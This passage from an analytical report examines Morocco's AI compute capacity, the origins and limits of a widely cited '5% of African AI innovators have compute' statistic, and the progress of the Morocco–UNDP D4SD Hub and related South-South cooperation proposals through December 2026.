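| B200 | about 40 teraflops | about 125 |
| B300 | about 1.3 teraflops | about 3,900 |

Seventy-five H100s would fit in ten servers. The newer chips do worse because Nvidia has traded 64-bit performance for AI speed, so the B300 row reflects that choice more than Toubkal's performance.

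Even the figure of 75 H100s overstates Toubkal's capacity for AI. For training a language model, the machine she cited is equivalent to closer to ten. An H100 reaches nearly 1,000 teraflops at 16 bits, about fifteen times its 64-bit speed, while Toubkal's general-purpose Intel processors only about double their speed by dropping to 32 bits.

Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026), in *Take the Train*, say Toubkal is arguably equivalent to a single Nvidia server with eight A100 chips. But they compare Toubkal's 64-bit score with the server's low-precision rating. At 64 bits, it would take about 32 such servers to match Toubkal. They also report that Toubkal gained about 20 A100s in 2022 and 12 H100s in 2025. These added chips can probably do more AI work than all the original processors together.

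That is enough to adapt an existing model but not to create one, so with this equipment Morocco's national models will have to start from someone else's weights. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If the 12 H100s ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they could train a 32-billion-parameter model such as K2 Think on a further billion tokens of Moroccan text in about 11 hours. Repeating Alibaba's original training of Qwen2.5 at that size, on some 18 trillion tokens, would take them about 23 years.

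Other countries have bought AI chips on a different scale. India, which hosted her in February, has acquired 38,000 through a national programme, according to Iida and colleagues. The African company Cassava Technologies plans to deploy up to 12,000 across several countries, including Morocco, at a cost of about $720 million.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

Africa is short of compute. Shore Africa's *UN urges Africa to borrow, boost revenue to fund AI infrastructure gap* (2026) reports a UN commission's finding that the continent has less than 1% of the world's data centres. UNDP's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* puts Africa's share of data-centre capacity below 2%.

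After El Fallah Seghrouchni's speech in New York, a UNDP official said that just 5% of AI innovators in Africa have the compute they need. The figure comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on UNDP's website. Celina Lee founded Zindi, a network whose members compete to solve data problems, and Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa. They looked at what 11,000 Zindi members used for computing. One per cent had graphics processors, the chips commonly used for AI, on site, and another 4% could pay for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Colab, a free Google service with usage limits.

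The analysis therefore measured what members of one network used, not what African innovators need. A student who enters a competition with a small model may need nothing more than Colab, yet counts among the 95%. A start-up that can afford two hours a day on an old chip counts among the 5%, and most of the paying group could afford no more. Zindi's members also do not represent everyone who works on AI in Africa, since a bank or a university with its own machines may have no reason to join. The analysts also had an interest in the findings, because they were asking for investment in African computing clusters.

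A safe reading of the 5% figure is that, in one large network of African data scientists, about one in twenty had paid or on-site access to AI chips. But the post opens by applying the figure to all of "Africa's AI talent". The World Economic Forum (2025) later repeated it as the share of innovators with "reliable access to advanced compute", a stricter standard than the 5% had to meet.

The same World Economic Forum article gives a better measure of the problem, estimating unmet demand for training models at 7 million chip-hours over three years. That is equivalent to about 270 chips running day and night. Cassava's planned 12,000 chips could supply all 7 million chip-hours in under a month. The estimate leaves out the chips needed to run finished models for the public, and demand would grow if access were easier. Even so, the present shortage for training is small enough that a group of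 states could buy the computing capacity to cover it.

Putting the chips in Africa would not make them accessible to everyone there. Manouan and colleagues point out that cloud companies generally ask for an international bank card and charge in dollars, while only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021 and many pay by mobile money. Even when a data centre has plenty of spare capacity, a developer in Lagos or Accra can be unable to use it because they lack the right card or because the naira or the cedi has fallen.

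## What cooperation among developing countries does she propose, and what has it produced?

El Fallah Seghrouchni wants African and Arab states to share the cost of AI by building datasets, models and expertise together. In New York in June 2026 she spoke of moving "from isolated national initiatives to shared regional capability", according to the United Nations transcript. Diplomats call joint work among developing countries South-South cooperation, or triangular cooperation when a richer country or an international body supports it.

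She argued that these countries should cooperate because they have the same needs in education, health, agriculture, public services, digital identity, language technologies and youth employment. She later added that they have similar languages and cultures. A UNDP official at the roundtable said that Morocco's neighbours can adopt a Moroccan solution far more easily than one from a rich country, because they share its languages and have similar legal traditions and comparable budgets.

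Some groups of countries share languages. Egypt and Jordan could both use a good Arabic model, and Algeria, like Morocco, has Amazigh speakers. People speak varieties of Fula from Senegal to Nigeria, so developers in those two countries could pool recordings.

This is less true of Morocco and the first three countries in its regional programme: Senegal, Malawi and Nigeria. Senegal shares French with Morocco and has a legal system with French roots. Nigeria and Malawi govern in English and took much of their law from Britain, and Malawi is far poorer than Morocco. A model trained on Darija and Moroccan law would be little use to a ministry in Malawi. Methods would be easier to reuse, such as how to remove names from court records or collect speech in a language with few texts. But they don't have to come from a neighbour, as Japan's work on legal test questions shows.

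### The D4SD Hub

She pursues this cooperation mainly through the Digital for Sustainable Development (D4SD) Hub, which Morocco and UNDP launched in New York on 26 September 2025. In Times of AI's *GITEX AFRICA Morocco*, she calls it "an Arab-African digital cooperation platform" for sharing expertise, developing skills and deploying AI. UNDP (2025) gives a three-year budget of $38 million, including $8 million from Morocco and $1 million in kind from UNDP, but does not name a source for the other $29 million.

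The name "Digital for Sustainable Development" predates Morocco's hub. UNDP launched a partnership of that name for the Arab states, with Bahrain as co-host (UNDP, 2023), and held the partnership's second global meeting with Egypt (UNDP, 2024). Morocco's hub is based in Rabat and also covers African countries outside the Arab world.

According to its website, the D4SD Hub plans to carry out AI readiness assessments and run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies could try out a product under a regulator's supervision. A marketplace would connect governments with start-ups and researchers. The hub also plans to offer fellowships, an AI leadership course for women, open-source software that countries write together, and finance that mixes public and private money.

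Morocco and UNDP lead the hub, and in their public descriptions of it they don't mention a board that would include the countries it serves. At the roundtable, the UNDP official said that Senegal, Malawi and Nigeria were in its first "acceleration cohort" but did not say what each would receive. UNDP had already assessed Malawi's AI landscape. It has done this with more than 25 governments, so Malawi might well have been assessed without the hub.

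Nigeria's involvement looked tentative in the summer of 2026. The Moroccan government portal Maroc.ma (2026) reports that El Fallah Seghrouchni met Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's digital economy minister, in Geneva in July and began discussing a possible partnership in digital transformation and AI. UNDP had named Nigeria as a pilot country a month earlier.

### A Horizon programme for Africa and the Arab world

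El Fallah Seghrouchni's most specific proposal was for something "like European Commission for Africa and Arab world" to fund joint research across the two regions. She made it after Ilaria Carnevali, UNDP's representative in Morocco, asked the roundtable which single theme would benefit most from international cooperation. Carnevali suggested government skills, computing infrastructure and language data, but El Fallah Seghrouchni chose research and development.

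She modelled the proposal on Horizon, the European Union's research programme, on which she had worked for a long time. The participating countries would choose "flagships", problems especially important to them, and pay teams from several countries to work on these problems. She said that building skills requires qualified teachers and that the region's hard problems have no ready-made solution on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. She said that without research, countries would struggle, "doing the same but badly".

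Her example was water, which she said is a different problem in southern Morocco than in France or Germany. An irrigation model trained on German farms would have learned little about oases or long droughts. Teams in Morocco, Tunisia and Jordan could pool their measurements and build a better one. They wouldn't need to exclude Europe, since southern Spain is dry too. Since 2018, PRIMA, an EU-backed partnership whose members include Morocco, Tunisia and Jordan, has funded research on water and farming around the Mediterranean.

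She also said that Africa produces less than 1% of the world's research publications. That is too low for the whole continent, since UNESCO's 2015 science report counted 33,282 African articles in 2014, or 2.6% of the world total. Her figure fits sub-Saharan Africa excluding South Africa, at about 0.7%, or she may have meant AI research alone. Even 2.6% is very little for a continent that had about 16% of the world's people at the time, so the correction doesn't seriously weaken her argument.

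Horizon Europe, the current programme, has about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027, mostly from the EU's common budget. The European Commission publishes calls for proposals on specific topics. A team normally needs organisations from at least three countries, one of them an EU member. Independent experts score each proposal on its scientific quality, likely impact and work plan, and the Commission funds the best ones until the money for that call runs out. In research projects, the grant covers the direct costs plus another 25% of that amount for overheads. The lead partner receives an advance, passes on the other partners' shares, and gets later payments once the Commission has accepted the team's reports.

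The common budget would be the hardest part to copy. Horizon spends roughly as much in a day as the D4SD Hub plans to spend in three years. If a joint project cost $3 million, Morocco's $8 million would pay for two, and the hub's full $38 million would pay for twelve, with almost nothing left for its other work. A sizable fund would need money from the Gulf states, development banks or donors outside the region, and they would expect a say in which topics it funded.

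It would also need an institution that governments trust to send money across borders, audit laboratories and recover misspent money. If the institution judged proposals on quality alone, most grants would probably go to countries with strong universities, such as Egypt and South Africa. The EU has the same difficulty and reserves part of Horizon for members with weaker research. Without a similar reserve, Malawi would have little reason to pay in.

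The roundtable's moderator, who works on AI at UNDP, said even scientists in rich countries move to companies because companies have the money and the compute. To keep researchers, a grant would therefore have to cover salaries and computing time as well as travel and meetings. The fund could use African and Arab scientists abroad as reviewers. The moderator said Nigeria had drawn on its diaspora to write its national AI policy.

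Morocco already belongs to a much richer partnership, Current AI, which it helped found at the Paris summit in February 2025. Current AI promotes AI in the public interest and started with $400 million, more than ten times the hub's planned budget. MAP lists Nigeria, Kenya and Chile among the founders, along with Germany, Finland, Slovenia and Switzerland. African governments in Current AI therefore have to agree on priorities with richer members and technology companies, whereas El Fallah Seghrouchni wants a fund in which Africa and the Arab world choose the problems. MAP does not report what Morocco paid in or how much would go to African projects.

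### The Jazari institutes and Rally AI

She offered two Moroccan projects as models for other countries. The Jazari institutes are meant to bring universities, start-ups, industry and public offices together to apply AI to practical problems. The UNDP official said Morocco launched the network in January 2026. In June, El Fallah Seghrouchni discussed a pan-African centre for smart cities that Morocco would host within the institutes, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco Strengthens Partnerships with UN on Artificial Intelligence, South-South Cooperation*.

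Another government could copy the institutes' design, but it would have no results to judge it by. In November 2026 her successor, Ahmed Rahhou, spoke to parliament about getting the institutes running sooner, according to the news site Alyaoum24 (2026). At least some of them were therefore probably not yet working ten months after the launch.

Rally AI was a four-day event in June 2026 at Merzouga, a village beside the dunes of south-eastern Morocco. She said that 1,000 young people built AI solutions there in 45-degree heat, hardly sleeping, and that participants took care of those with disabilities. In her prepared speech, she referred to "thousands" of participants in the wider initiative. She called the result "just amazing" but described none of the solutions. Events like this are good for attracting young people to a field and introducing them to each other. The best teams would need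 money and a customer for months afterwards to produce something a ministry can use, and she mentioned neither.

### What the hub had delivered by December 2026

The hub has certainly held events. Morocco's head of government opened its pavilion at GITEX Africa in April 2026, where a series of "D4SD Talks" covered AI skills for young people, digital health and cooperation within the Global South, according to Onyeagoro (2026), in *Morocco Launches D4SD Pavilion at GITEX Africa 2026 to Drive Digital Transformation*. There have also been new announcements. Whitehead (2026), in *Morocco Partners With UNDP to Launch Women's Leadership Academy*, covers one from July. Several larger plans were still at an early stage in the latest public accounts:

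| Plan | Latest known position | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI marketplace for models, datasets and expertise | Still a "future" service | The North Africa Post, June 2026 |
| Arab-African alliance on AI and data science | Ministers and others discussed how to create it | UNDP, September 2025 |
| Membership of the UN's alliance for South-South and triangular cooperation | Talks on joining | The North Africa Post, June 2026 |
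| Advisory board on research | El Fallah Seghrouchni asked for volunteers | United Nations, June 2026 |

Neither Morocco nor UNDP appears to have named any advisory board members by December or committed money to the research fund. Neither has published an account of the hub's spending.

At the launch, Dima Al-Khatib, who directs the UN Office for South-South Cooperation, said the hub's real value lay in turning strategies into "tangible services citizens can use", according to the D4SD Hub's *Launch Announcement* (2025). There is no public evidence of such a service in Senegal, Malawi or Nigeria. The hub was only about 14 months into a three-year term, and a public service can easily take longer than that to build. By then, though, the hub could have published a work plan for each pilot country, with a budget and a date.

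Morocco's clearest recent product came from a partnership with the French developer Mistral AI. In September 2026 the ministry and the company announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Darija, and transcribe speech. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports the announcement and the UN scientific panel's advice to adapt existing technology to local needs. The panel also wants governments to test models in local languages and dialects before public services use them. Other Arab states could start by testing the Moroccan tools on their own dialects, a small project that would suit the hub well.

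### Does the hub mainly serve Morocco?

A sceptic could argue that the hub does more for Morocco's standing than for anyone's ability to use AI. UNDP wrote at the launch that Morocco "asserts its leadership" through the hub. Assahifa's *Morocco to Launch “Digital for Sustainable Development” Initiative at UN General Assembly* says it positions the country as a digital hub between Africa and the Arab world. The pavilion was at a fair that Morocco hosts, and the talks on smart cities concerned another pan-African centre in Morocco.

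Several other African initiatives compete for that role. The African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025) presents a continental AI strategy that covers skills, infrastructure and data sovereignty. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 states with its secretariat in Rwanda, has set up an Africa AI Council. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund, though that amount was a target and had not been raised.

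UNDP itself supports several of the alternatives. In Kenya, it is helping to set up an AI skills centre at Konza, a new technology city, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Morocco Invests in Regional Digital Hub to Co-Develop, Pilot Digital Solutions*. UNDP's *The G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development officially opens in Rome* (2025) describes another hub for Africa, hosted by Italy, that opened three months before Morocco's launch. A small country's digital ministry could spend much of its time on assessments and summits for overlapping programmes.

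The best reply is that a regional programme needs a host willing to pay for it. The African Union's strategy has a much stronger claim to represent the continent, but an office and engineers need funding, and Morocco has promised $8 million. Governments that spend that much on their neighbours usually want some credit for it. Morocco's ambassador told the roundtable that his country had never claimed to be the model and was ready to help when others asked.

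If Senegal gets a working service out of the hub, it loses nothing by letting Morocco take the credit. But it could lose if Morocco alone decided which projects to fund, or if the shared data and software stayed on servers in Rabat under terms Morocco could change. The partners could prevent both by giving the pilot countries seats on the advisory board and releasing what they build under open licences, so that any country could leave and keep its copy. El Fallah Seghrouchni's own case for open-source AI supports this, because a state that depends on Rabat for its AI would still be a rule-taker.
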